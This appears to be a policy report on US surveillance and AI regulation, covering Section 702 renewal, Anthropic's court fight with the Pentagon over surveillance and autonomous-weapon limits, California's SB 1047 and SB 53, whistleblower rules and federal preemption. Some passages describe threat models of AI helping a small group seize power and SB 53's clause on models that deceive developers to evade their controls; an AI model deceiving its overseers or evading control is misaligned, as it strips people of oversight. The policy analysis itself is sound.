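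Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, told senators in December 2023 that requiring a warrant to search Section 702 data for Americans' communications would amount to a de facto ban on these searches. He argued that agents often search before they have enough evidence to satisfy a judge, and that even a successful application would take too long. The FBI also uses these searches to find Americans who may be targets of foreign hackers. Probable cause is an awkward test to apply to a victim, such as a hospital whose network is under attack.

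The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what the Fourth Amendment is for. If agents usually search before they have grounds for suspicion, a warrant rule would stop many searches, as Wray said, but civil liberties lawyers see that as a reason to have one. The best public evidence on the value of these searches is a 2023 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the programme's official watchdog. It said agencies had not shown that warrantless searches for Americans were nearly as valuable as Section 702 overall. The board's two Republican members objected to the majority's proposal that the surveillance court approve such searches. The evidence favours ARI, although it is now three years old. The board can no longer produce critical reports because, as ARI notes, it has lost most of its capacity.

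Democrats won the midterm elections in November and would take control of Congress in January. On 12 November, Demand Progress and 26 other groups asked congressional leaders not to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. According to Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), supporters of reform would have more leverage in the new Congress. However, Jim Himes, the leading Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, urged Republicans to renew the programme before the year ended, and Democratic Senator Mark Warner agreed that it would become harder afterwards, Common Dreams reported. A week later, *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill* (Guariglia, 2026) set out EFF's opposition to attaching the renewal to the defence bill.

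AI gave the campaigners a new argument for demands they had made for years. In the November letter, they wrote that AI tools are making it "cheaper and easier than ever" to analyse Americans' data at scale. AI did not obviously bring them new allies from the AI risk field. Common Dreams says the March signatories included AI groups, but the dozen it names are organisations such as the ACLU, EPIC, Friends of the Earth and Peace Action. The November signatories named by Common Dreams and Demand Progress are also mostly civil liberties and progressive groups. ARI argued for the same warrant rule in its own publication.

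### How surveillance could help a small group take power

AI risk organisations worry that AI could help a small group seize power, or keep power it ought to give up. This gives them a reason to oppose mass surveillance that is largely separate from individual privacy.

Their argument starts from the fact that no ruler governs alone. A president who wanted to ignore a lost election would need analysts to identify the people likely to resist, police officers to arrest them and soldiers to clear the streets. Any of these people can refuse, resign or tell a journalist, and the more of them a plot requires, the more likely somebody will. AI weakens this safeguard to the extent that it can do these people's jobs. Models that read everyone's messages could replace most of the analysts and identify the organisers of a protest movement before they had met each other. Autonomous weapons could replace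 some of the soldiers. A few officials, with engineers to run the systems, might then be enough to keep the president in power.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a related case in a January 2026 essay. He called for firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, even for democratic governments, to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". His company sells AI to such governments, so he does not write simply as an AI risk campaigner, but the two uses he singled out match the two kinds of labour a would-be dictator most needs to replace.

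This is among the less speculative arguments about catastrophic AI risk. It does not require superintelligence or a system that escapes its makers' control, and the history of Section 702 offers some evidence that officials turn surveillance on their political opponents. The November letter said that agencies had abused the programme to spy on left-wing and right-wing protesters, members of Congress, journalists, and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. It added that constitutional protections "should not depend on who is president", which is close to the AI risk argument except that it does not involve a coup.

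The later steps are harder to establish. Somebody still has to act on the model's list, and if the list has many mistakes, even loyal police officers would go to the wrong houses. A leader whose security forces are already loyal might not need AI. Nobody can say with much confidence how far cheap surveillance raises the chance of a successful coup in a country with working courts and a free press.

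The two arguments also call for somewhat different remedies. A warrant rule would help Ruth as long as the government obeys judges. Someone preparing for a government that no longer obeys judges would want protections that don't rely on its cooperation, such as models that refuse to compile lists of dissidents for anyone. Some measures that AI risk organisations favour, including licences for developers of powerful models, would give the state more control over the technology, so campaigners who fear concentrated power have to consider who would control licensing.

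### Anthropic's two refusals

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without a human decision.

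That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. In the e-mails that followed, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Amodei told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that the model might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

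The word "lawful" mattered because an agency can lawfully buy Ruth's location history. A contract that permits every lawful use would also let the agency use a model to combine her history with everyone else's and rank the results. The signatories of the March letter on Section 702 also connected purchased data to AI, citing a New York Times report that the Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow the analysis of commercial bulk data on Americans, including their locations and web browsing.

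On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it didn't, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced the label and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, according to Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

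Hegseth's main argument was that a company able to forbid the military to do something lawful has a veto over military operations, and that decisions about war belong to the president and the voters, "not unelected tech executives". As an example, Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had expected officials to call it in real time for permission if they needed an exception to one of its limits. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors had also objected to the power of unelected technology executives in 2023, from a very different political position.

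Michael also argued that the military could not rely on such a supplier. In the four-page memorandum justifying the label, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, made this point more cautiously in the only outside brief filed for the government in the appeals court. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter important technology creates a risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage.

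The argument about authority is serious, and it explains why the Pentagon might refuse to sign a contract on Anthropic's terms, but not why it needed to do more than refuse. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers to choose from, none of which had raised these concerns.

### What the rights groups told the courts

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. One, from 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Anthropic challenged its use in the federal district court in San Francisco. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, requires challenges to be filed in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Dozens of organisations and individuals filed amicus briefs, nearly all against the Pentagon, but the digital rights groups did not present a unified case.

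EFF joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, the libertarian Cato Institute and others in a brief arguing that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for its opinions. The groups also argued that forcing the company to change what Claude will say would be compelled speech, a theory that treats a model's output as protected expression. Lima-Strong and Hendrix (2026), in *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon*, quote the groups calling the Pentagon's label for Anthropic a "temper tantrum" and a textbook violation of the First Amendment.

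The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a Washington digital rights group, filed separately. Their *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026) asked the Washington court to accept a brief supporting temporary relief for Anthropic. Both groups came to the case through their work on surveillance. Their lawyers, Ashley Gorski and Patrick Toomey, had represented the Wikimedia Foundation in a lawsuit over the National Security Agency's surveillance of internet traffic. Both organisations also signed the March and November letters on Section 702.

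Access Now supported neither side. With the Center for Constitutional Rights, the Abolitionist Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, it told the San Francisco court that the whole collaboration between the Pentagon and Anthropic was unlawful. The groups argued that Claude helps the military select targets so fast that people have no time to check whether an attack is legal, even when someone formally approves it. They accused both parties of "already jointly committing war crimes", including in US strikes on Iran.

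EFF was also critical of Anthropic and said the company might still permit some uses of its products for surveillance. But a retaliation claim depends on why the government punished someone, so EFF could defend Anthropic's right to object without approving of the rest of its business. Access Now and its partners thought a dispute over two forbidden uses left out the permitted ones, which they believed were already killing civilians. They were more sceptical of company promises than EFF, but their argument gave the judge no direct help in deciding whether the label was legal.

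The main AI risk organisations did not file briefs, at least in the Washington case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* covers briefs filed up to late August and lists none from the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety, Encode or ARI. The filers it lists include 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, technology trade associations, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy group that filed with other researchers and writers on technology. The AI risk groups may not have filed because they employ few litigators, and their absence does not show what they thought of the dispute.

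AI workers came closest to making the AI risk case. Nearly 50 OpenAI and Google employees, writing in a personal capacity, told the court in San Francisco that today's best AI systems cannot safely handle fully autonomous lethal targeting and should not be available for mass surveillance of Americans. Their brief combined a technical claim about reliability with a claim about rights, as Amodei had in his e-mails.

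### Two courts and two answers

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond, and broken the 2010 law. She relied heavily on the government's behaviour. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security only days before calling it a danger. On 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, the company's new model for cybersecurity.

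Lin also examined the technical claim. No one disputed, she wrote, that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the military's systems. Each new version of Claude completely replaces the old one, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it before use. The Justice Department replied that AI models are too large and opaque for the military to inspect as it would a piece of hardware. But that is true of every large model, and the government conceded that Anthropic's was no riskier in this respect than its rivals'.

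On 25 September the appeals court in Washington ruled the other way, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered necessary and allowed by contract. He held that what mattered under the 2018 law was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) adds that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other law and no reason to doubt the company's good intentions.

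The rulings conflict less on the law than on the facts. Lin looked for evidence that an adversary might sabotage a system, and found a supplier that had openly stated its terms. Katsas thought an honest supplier could still be a risk if it built its restrictions into the next version of the product. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought this stretched the 2018 law too far. She wrote that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk that justifies a blacklist (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Her reading seems more natural for a law about supply chain security. Katsas's reading would let the Pentagon exclude any AI company that trains its models to refuse certain requests, as all the large developers do.

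Warnings about AI risk helped the government here. At the hearing in May, Katsas had worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao had called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. AI safety researchers have said much the same for years. Anthropic concluded that the military should not use Claude for certain tasks, while the judges concluded that the military had grounds to distrust Anthropic. In November the America First Policy Institute went further and cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier models against it, according to Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026). Developers that warn the public candidly about their products now have to consider how government lawyers might use those warnings against them.

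The September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors from using it in their work for the department. It does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Lin's order still blocks the designation under the 2010 law, but she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

Neither decision helps Ruth. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon could still buy her location history and give it to a model from a company with fewer objections. EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) welcomed Lin's decision but complained that Congress had left Americans' privacy to "the whims of private companies". EFF did not want a few people at the military and an AI company to set the limits of surveillance in closed contract talks. Hegseth would presumably agree that companies shouldn't set those limits. EFF wants a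 statute that binds every agency and every supplier, which the campaigners on Section 702 also asked for.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A week later, 17 former national security officials who had served presidents of both parties supported the request. They warned that companies would stop adopting safeguards if the Pentagon could blacklist them for any safeguard it disliked (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse,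 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expects the court to take the case anyway, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

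## Transparency, audits and whistleblower protection in frontier AI laws

The judges in the Pentagon case had to assess Claude largely from what Anthropic and the government told them. Legislators have the same problem with every frontier model, because the developer runs the tests and chooses which results to publish. California has tried twice to change that. SB 1047 would have made developers responsible for preventing catastrophes, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to explain publicly how they try to prevent catastrophes. Digital rights groups were wary of SB 1047, and some privacy groups supported SB 53.

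### The two California bills compared

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills. After the veto, Newsom set up an expert working group led by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and two others. SB 53 follows some of the recommendations in the group's June 2025 report. The bill passed the Senate 29 to 8 and the Assembly 45 to 7, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* (2025).

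The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed SB 1047 in June 2024. Its analysis of SB 53 (2025), written shortly before that bill passed, also summarises SB 1047, which had been vetoed. The table compares the main clauses of the two bills.

| Clause | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million |
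| Publication | Safety records with redactions; the state attorney general could request full copies | A yearly reviewed safety framework (large developers only) and a transparency report for each new model, with redactions |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, in the June 2024 version | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Audits | Compulsory, by an outside auditor | None; large developers describe how they use outside evaluators |
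| Liability | No release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm; penalties of up to 10% of the computing cost of training, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish or report, misleads the public or breaks its own framework |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down models they control | No such duty |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees who report breaches to the attorney general or Labor Commissioner | Protection for employees who work on the risk of critical incidents, plus an anonymous internal channel at large developers |
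| Public computing cluster | A consortium to plan "CalCompute" | A consortium to plan "CalCompute" |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

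The biggest difference between the bills is what a developer could be punished for. Under SB 1047, a company whose $100 million model caused deaths could have faced a penalty of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat offence. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company with the heavier duties. But the attorney general can act even if no one has been hurt, for example when a large developer skips a test it had promised to run. However, developers write their own frameworks, and the law sets no minimum standard for what they must promise.

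### EFF's letter and its later opposition

On 26 March 2024 EFF took a "support if amended" position on SB 1047 in a letter to the chair of the state senate's judiciary committee. Hayley Tsukayama, who signed the letter, asked Wiener to refocus the bill on CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for people who can't afford the machines that large AI companies own. This change would have removed nearly everything the bill's AI risk sponsors wanted.

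Tsukayama first criticized the bill's definitions. The bill counted a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" by a model as a safety incident unless a user had requested it, but didn't define "sustained sequence" or "unsafe behavior". It also listed several hazardous capabilities and added other threats "of comparable severity". She asked who would decide which threats were comparable, by what measure and with whose input. She warned that if very few people understood how to comply, only the richest companies could keep building AI systems.

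To show why developers can't simply certify a model as safe, the letter used an example from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. A phishing e-mail might tell someone to click on a link about an urgent deadline. The e-mail looks ordinary, and the malicious part is on the linked web page, which the model has no access to. Developers could stop the model from writing phishing e-mails only by stopping it from writing any e-mails.

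This made the bill's criminal penalties look especially harsh. Developers could be prosecuted if they declared a model safe and turned out to be wrong, which Tsukayama called a penalty for "failing to predict the future correctly". The bill gave them 30 days to correct honest mistakes, but she thought problems might take longer to appear. Still, she said it "should be standard" for developers to assess the harm their systems could cause.

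EFF also objected on privacy grounds. The bill would have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to collect customers' personal information, give records to state officials on request, and have a way to shut a model down. The bill didn't make clear when officials could demand the records or the shutdown, and EFF feared "troublesome government control" over models that people were using lawfully.

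Finally, the letter argued that focusing on long-term catastrophe distracts from harms "directly before us". Its praise for CalCompute was conditional on California fully funding the cluster and keeping it independent of the companies it was meant to compete with.

In June 2024 the Assembly committee still listed EFF and Oakland Privacy, a local group that campaigns against surveillance, under "support if amended" for SB 1047. By October EFF opposed the bill, and its review of the legislative session counted the bill's defeat as a victory, along with those of bills on age verification and police face recognition (EFF, 2024). EFF still liked CalCompute, but it objected to rules it considered confusing and to a "shaky self-certification mechanism".

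EFF's complaint about self-certification fits the March text better than the later versions. In June the committee had removed a clause that let developers exempt a model from most duties by declaring it harmless before training it, and had made outside audits compulsory from 2028. EFF still had some grounds for the complaint, because developers would have had to certify their own compliance every year.

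By then EFF sounded rather like the technology industry. It dismissed fears of "machines going rogue and taking over the world", while a trade group quoted in Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* accused legislators of relying on "science fiction fantasies". But Chamber of Progress was defending California's largest technology companies, while EFF wanted lawmakers to regulate harms that were already happening. Newsom's veto message included arguments that suited both. He warned against curtailing innovation and objected that SB 1047 ignored whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data, as digital rights groups usually ask.

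### Whose objections did SB 53 answer?

SB 53 met several of EFF's objections, though the legislature did not credit EFF with the changes in its analyses. Removing the customer checks was the clearest gain for privacy. The new definition of catastrophic risk is a closed list that omits the earlier reference to comparable threats. Developers no longer face a penalty for a wrong prediction, provided they follow their own framework and make their public statements in good faith.

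Before the veto, Wiener dropped a criminal penalty from SB 1047 and changed its standard for developers to "reasonable care". Dropping the penalty addressed complaints from both EFF and the California Chamber of Commerce about potential criminal liability. Anthropic endorsed the bill after these changes, according to Communications of the ACM's *California's AI Act Vetoed*.

EFF had less success with its other two requests. SB 53 still focuses on catastrophic risks and does nothing directly about the present harms EFF wanted legislators to address. EFF also wanted a fully funded CalCompute cluster, but SB 53 only calls for a 14-member consortium to design it and report by January 2027, if the legislature provides the money. A coalition of business and free-market groups had already complained in 2024, in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, that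 the cluster had shrunk to "a mere feasibility study".

Most of the changes to the bill during the summer of 2025 responded to industry concerns. According to the committee's July 2025 analysis, the bill would have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. By September, amendments had removed the audit requirement, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They had also removed the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer, and instead had the state's Department of Technology advise the legislature on it.

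Legislators also reduced public disclosure about internal use. A company may run a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. The July text required developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use, but under the final law large developers send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so digital rights groups can't get them through the records requests they routinely file with other agencies.

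The definition of a reportable incident also narrowed. In July it included any loss of control that caused financial damage, but the final law covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in with no reported injuries, like the one at Hugging Face in 2026, would not count on that ground. It might still qualify under a clause on models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception demonstrably and materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

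The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still objected. They wanted 60 days to correct violations and thought a $1 million penalty was excessive for a paperwork error. They also argued that the law should depend on how dangerous a model is rather than how much its developer earns, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model. The governor's working group had given a similar warning about thresholds based on company size. The criticism is fair, because a small company that trained a model above the computing threshold would have to report incidents but would not have to publish a safety framework or the results of its risk assessments.

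### The coalition behind SB 53

The three sponsors of SB 53 were Encode, the Secure AI Project (which works on AI safety policy) and Economic Security California Action (an economic justice group). Encode and Economic Security California Action had also sponsored SB 1047, together with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The Action Fund is not on either of the legislature's September 2025 lists of SB 53 supporters.

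The Assembly committee compiled one of those lists, and the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) compiled the other. The table sorts the main names from both.

| Kind of organisation | Supporters of SB 53 |
|---|---|
| AI risk and AI safety research | Future of Life Institute, Center for AI Policy, AI Futures Project, Redwood Research, Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, Existential Risk Observatory, Center for Human-Compatible AI, The Midas Project |
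| Privacy and technology accountability | Oakland Privacy, Public Interest Privacy Center, Center for Digital Democracy, Center for AI and Digital Policy, TechEquity Action, Tech Oversight California |
| Children, parents and young people | Common Sense Media, Parents Together Action, Mothers Against Media Addiction, Children's Advocacy Institute, Young People's Alliance |
| Trade unions | California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California, a district council of the Iron Workers |
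| Support for whistleblowers | The Signals Network |
| Companies and universities | Anthropic, Elicit, University of California |
| Political groups | California Democratic Party, Indivisible California StateStrong |

The big national digital rights groups EFF, EPIC and the ACLU appear on neither list, as supporters or as opponents. After the law passed, EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* described it as a pared-down version of SB 1047 and noted that it dropped several testing and safety requirements. Oakland Privacy's change of position is the best evidence that privacy campaigners found the narrower bill easier to accept. The group moved from "support if amended" in 2024 to unconditional support in 2025, although the lists don't give its reasons.

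CalCompute gave organisations that were not particularly concerned with catastrophic risk a reason to join the coalition. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, said in a statement published by Encode that it would "democratize access" to computing power that a few wealthy companies control. SB 1047, the earlier bill that was vetoed, also had broad support. Its sponsors' own count of supporters, reproduced in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, included several large unions, more than 180 artists and the National Organization for Women.

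### Facts that only the companies have

Disclosure rules appeal to both digital rights and AI risk organisations because each needs information that only the developers have. Suppose a company tests an unreleased model and finds that it gives useful advice on growing a dangerous virus and sometimes repeats people's home addresses from its training data. The Future of Life Institute would want the first finding and EPIC the second. Neither can reproduce the tests, because outsiders can test only the released product, after the company has added safeguards. They also can't see the training data or find out what managers knew when they approved the release.

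The working group compared this with the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and hid the evidence. Regulators and courts could have acted earlier if they had seen the companies' research. The comparison is relevant to both privacy and AI risk advocates, because a lawyer suing over a leaked address and a campaigner worried about a pandemic would each want to know what the AI company had found and when.

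Disclosure also avoids the main disputes between digital rights and AI risk groups. Campaigners can demand test results without agreeing on which harm matters most, and a company can publish those results without collecting data about its users. In its letter on SB 1047, EFF accepted that developers should assess risks, though it criticised much else in the bill.

Whistleblower protection is valuable because a company can leave an embarrassing result out of its report, and often only an employee will know. In June 2024, current and former employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", asking companies to be more open about risks. They listed both present and future harms: "the further entrenchment of existing inequalities", manipulation, misinformation and loss of control that might end in human extinction.

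Audits serve the same purpose more systematically, since an outsider can compare a company's public claims with its records. Without them, the public mostly has to trust the company. Anthropic supported SB 53 on the principle of "trust but verify" and argued that legal duties would stop companies from cutting back on disclosure to keep up with competitors. That is a good argument for compulsory disclosure, though the law requires relatively little change from Anthropic, which already published similar documents. But legislators removed the audits, which would have provided much of the verification.

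### Which employees can speak

SB 53 has no auditors, so it relies heavily on employees, but it protects fewer of them than it first appears to. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, points out that the special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who comes across an alarming test result doesn't qualify. Neither does a contractor, even one the company hired to look for dangerous behaviour.

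Luskin also objects to the threshold of 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, protects whistleblowers without any such threshold. She fears that lawyers would spend years arguing over whether a danger was large enough, and that employees would keep quiet rather than take the risk.

This criticism is persuasive but slightly overstated. Employees need only reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic danger exists, and they can report violations of the law's disclosure rules without showing any danger. A safety researcher who finds that a large developer skipped a test promised in its framework therefore has a fairly simple case. California's general whistleblower law also protects other employees who report illegal conduct, but it may not help someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

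Luskin prefers the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Republican Senator Chuck Grassley proposed in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a possible security vulnerability or violation in good faith. It would also void agreements that force whistleblowers into private arbitration and specify their remedies, whereas SB 53 doesn't mention back pay or damages. Whistleblower protection has advocates in both privacy and AI safety. Luskin works on consumer privacy at Princeton, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund lists whistleblower protection among its policy priorities.

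New York's RAISE Act, which Encode also backed, was stricter than SB 53 in several respects when both houses passed it in June 2025. It protected contractors as well as employees, required developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. These terms are from the bill sent to Governor Kathy Hochul, not the final law. Unlike SB 53, the bill did not require a transparency report for each released model or an internal channel for employees' concerns.

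### What an audit for catastrophe can miss

A model that is harming people could pass even a strict audit under a frontier law. In a hypothetical example, a retail chain uses a frontier model to rank 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar qualifications for store manager jobs. The model recommends interviews for 300 of the men and 180 of the women, perhaps because it marks applicants down for career breaks.

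An auditor hired to check a developer for catastrophic risk tests whether its model helps with biological weapons, carries out cyberattacks on its own or evades control. She also checks that the developer has followed its published framework. The model passes, and her report is accurate. Her instructions don't cover job applicants, and the developer might not be able to answer questions about them anyway, because the retail chain holds the hiring records.

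An auditor looking for discrimination would start with the retail chain. He would find that the model recommended 30% of the men and 18% of the women, so a woman's chance of an interview was 60% of a man's. American employment regulators generally treat anything below 80% as a warning sign. He wouldn't need access to the model's inner workings, and he would have no reason to test it with questions about viruses. If the developer had also kept the applicants' CVs and used them for training, both auditors could miss it, because finding out would require tracing the personal data.

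The first auditor could also test for bias, for instance by giving the model identical CVs under men's and women's names. But a law would have to require the test and place a separate duty on employers and government agencies that use the model, and SB 53 does neither.

California legislators considered AB 2930, a bill on discriminatory algorithms, at the same time as SB 1047. The Senate's appropriations committee weakened both bills in August 2024, according to Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*. The narrower AB 2930 still applied to certain employment decisions, such as hiring, but no longer to the state government's own AI systems. Byte Back's *California Privacy and AI Legislation Update* (2024) lists EFF, a digital rights group, among the bill's opponents, along with the American Staffing Association, which represents employment agencies.

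## The US fight over federal override of state AI laws

Congress could override most of California's and New York's requirements for frontier AI developers with a single clause. The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can override particular state rules or bar states from regulating a whole subject. Since 2025, technology companies and the Trump administration have pressed Congress to do this for AI. Their opponents include privacy groups, AI risk organisations, trade unions and many Republicans.

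### One incident under three kinds of federal law

Suppose a state requires AI developers to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, while federal law allows 15 days. On 1 June, a developer learns that someone has copied the weights, or trained parameters, of its newest model.

If the federal law is a floor, the developer must report to the state by the morning of 4 June and to the federal regulator by 16 June. The developer would probably send both the same report by the earlier date. If the federal law is a ceiling, the developer can wait until 16 June. The state can't fine it for missing the earlier deadline, and can't pass a new law that sets a shorter deadline.

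A temporary freeze on state rules works like a ceiling while it lasts. If Congress froze them for three years, the developer could ignore the state's 72-hour deadline until the freeze ended. The state could then enforce it again, unless Congress renewed the freeze. If Congress also created no federal duty to report, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft to anyone during the freeze.

Even without a preemption clause, courts strike down a state rule if a company can't obey both it and federal law, or if the rule defeats the federal law's purpose. Lawyers call this conflict preemption. It probably wouldn't help the developer here, because reporting within 72 hours also meets the 15-day deadline. Companies that want to escape stricter state rules therefore need Congress to override those rules explicitly.

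### Two defeats in Congress and an executive order

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill, with no federal safety rules to replace them. More than 100 organisations wrote to House leaders in May to oppose the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, then forced a vote on it, and the Senate removed it by 99 to 1 on 1 July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Late that year Republican leaders tried to attach an override to the annual defence bill but gave up in December because they lacked support.

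President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also made states with AI laws the administration considered "onerous" ineligible for part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which existing federal law would override a state law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted.

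EPIC has opposed each of these moves, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Its legal argument is about who has the power to override state law. An executive order instructs federal officials and cannot repeal a state statute. Federal agencies can sometimes override state rules, but only with power that Congress has given them. Four days after the order, EPIC's executive director, Alan Butler, wrote that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws or ban states from regulating AI. In July, EPIC told the FTC that it had no power to preempt state law either.

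EPIC's position on the general rule is well supported. The FTC's position looks particularly weak, since a policy statement only announces how an agency reads the law and doesn't bind a court. But the task force doesn't need the power that Butler says the president lacks, because it can ask judges to strike down state laws that violate the Constitution or an existing federal statute. Under EPIC's argument, the government's lawyers can still bring these challenges, but they must find such a violation in each case.

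The administration has also pressured states in court. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 law on discrimination by automated systems. Before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that relies mostly on notices to the people affected. EPIC complained that it removed many important safety and testing requirements. Colorado had already postponed the original law in 2025, so the lawsuits weren't the only reason for the change.

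In Utah, a letter from the White House was enough to stop a state AI bill. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed a bill much like California's SB 53, which would have required published safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which later died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia still won a Republican primary in June, beating a sitting state senator with 69.5% of the vote.

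### The June draft and the letters against it

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would bar states from making or enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. In return, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety plans and have licensed auditors check every six months whether they were following them. These federal requirements would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

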